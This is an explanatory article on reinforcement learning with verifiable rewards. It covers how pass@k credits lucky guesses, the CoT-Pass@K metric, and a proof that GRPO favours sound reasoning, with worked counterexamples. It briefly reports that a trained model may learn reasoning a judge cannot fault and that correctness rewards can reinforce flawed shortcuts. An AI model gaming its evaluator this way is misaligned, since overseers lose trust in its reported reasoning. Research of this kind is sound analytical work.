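Pass@k gives full credit for a lucky guess, which becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this inflates base models' scores on hard math questions. An earlier version of the paper (2025) gives an example in which the base model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square and still reached the correct answer, 480.

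They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if the answer and the reasoning are both correct. If a model makes $G$ attempts at a question and $D$ of them meet this standard, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

The usual estimate of pass@k has the same form, with the number of correct answers in place of $D$. Suppose 5 of 100 attempts have the correct answer, but only one of those has sound reasoning. Pass@10 is then about 42%, and CoT-Pass@10 is 10%.

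Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that DAPO's researchers had trained from it. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 judged each chain of thought three times. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on two easier math benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

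These results depend on the judge. Its instructions count missing steps as errors, so it may reject terse but basically sound solutions and favor long reasoning of the sort DAPO produces. Most of the published manual checks cover base-model solutions that the judge rejected, so they provide less evidence about whether it wrongly accepts the trained model's solutions. Wen and colleagues themselves suggest that the trained model has learned to write reasoning in which this judge can't find errors.

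Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading some of the base model's solutions to AIME 2024 questions that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Of the six questions they could classify, five had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The same was true of 24 out of 25 similarly difficult questions from the grade-school test GSM8K. Guessing therefore can't explain all of the base models' success, though the AIME sample is tiny.

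Programming provides cleaner evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. On programming problems, Wen and colleagues found a gain that persisted as the number of attempts grew, even with ordinary pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA trained with reinforcement learning from a distilled R1 model, beat its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1 showed a similar gain on the latest version they tested.

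Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with DeepCoder-14B, another programming model trained from a distilled R1 model. The recipes and model sizes differ, and either could explain the different results. But the AceReason result shows that correctness rewards do not inevitably cause narrowing. The dispute was still going in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appeared, its title a nearly word-for-word reply to Yue and colleagues.

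### When a correctness reward favours sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO encourages sound reasoning without ever checking it. Let $p$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that such a response has the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance for a response with unsound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

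where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The proof assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, which Wen and colleagues justify by saying that pretraining gives models a basic grasp of logic. The first advantage is then positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

For example, suppose 20% of responses are sound, and that sound responses are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. The average advantages are then +0.97 for sound responses and −0.24 for unsound ones. If the unsound responses instead use a shortcut that is also right 90% of the time, $\alpha - \beta$ and both averages are zero, so training favours neither method. If the shortcut is right more often than careful working, because long calculations give the model more chances to make mistakes, the signs reverse and training favours the shortcut.

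The assumption can also hold at first and fail later. Consider a model with three ways of responding:

| Way of responding | Share of responses | Chance of a right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 20% | 90% | +0.8 |
| Reliable shortcut | 30% | 90% | +0.8 |
| Poor guess | 50% | 10% | −0.8 |

The unsound responses (the last two rows) are right 40% of the time on average, so the assumption holds and sound reasoning becomes more common. But use of the shortcut grows at the same rate. Once the poor guesses are gone, about 40% of responses are sound and 60% use the shortcut, and both kinds earn the same reward. The theorem is correct that sound reasoning increases at the start of training, but it doesn't guarantee that most of the reasoning will end up sound.

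Something similar may have happened when Wen and colleagues reran the DAPO recipe. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median question, only about 70% of the correct answers came with reasoning that the judge accepted. A group of answers gives no learning signal when all of them are correct, so a correctness reward can't remove the flawed reasoning that remains. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also say their assumption may fail when a model has biases or false beliefs from pretraining.

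### Whether the two results conflict

| | Yu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 40 kinds of puzzles and exercises, one at a time | About 17,000 competition math problems |
| Main model | Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-trained | Qwen2.5-32B, base model |
| What they measure | Whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and whether a verifier can recover it | Whether a judge finds the reasoning free of errors |
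| Result | Measures fell on nearly half the tasks | More sound solutions on AIME |

The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. In competition math, a model that skips the working will usually get the answer wrong, so the assumption that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ is reasonable. Yu and colleagues found that both of their measures improved there. On many of the puzzles, answering directly worked as well as the model's own reasoning, and Wen and colleagues' proof gives no reason to expect improvement in that case.

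On the eight puzzles with worked examples, good step-by-step reasoning did produce more right answers, but the untrained model rarely reasoned that way. The shortcut should therefore be compared with the reasoning the model currently produces, and a few examples can change which does better. Model size probably matters for the same reason, although no experiment here varies size and task together.

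The studies also measure different properties, so a chain of thought can score well on one and badly on another. Yu and colleagues present a chain of thought from their trained math model as an example of clearer, more detailed reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region between $y = |x|$ and $y = 3 - |x|$, a square with an area of 4.5. The model describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and calculates an area of 4.5. A verifier could easily follow these steps to the right answer, and the answer may well depend on them, but the triangle doesn't exist. CoT-Pass@K should therefore reject the solution, although the correctness reward gives it full marks.
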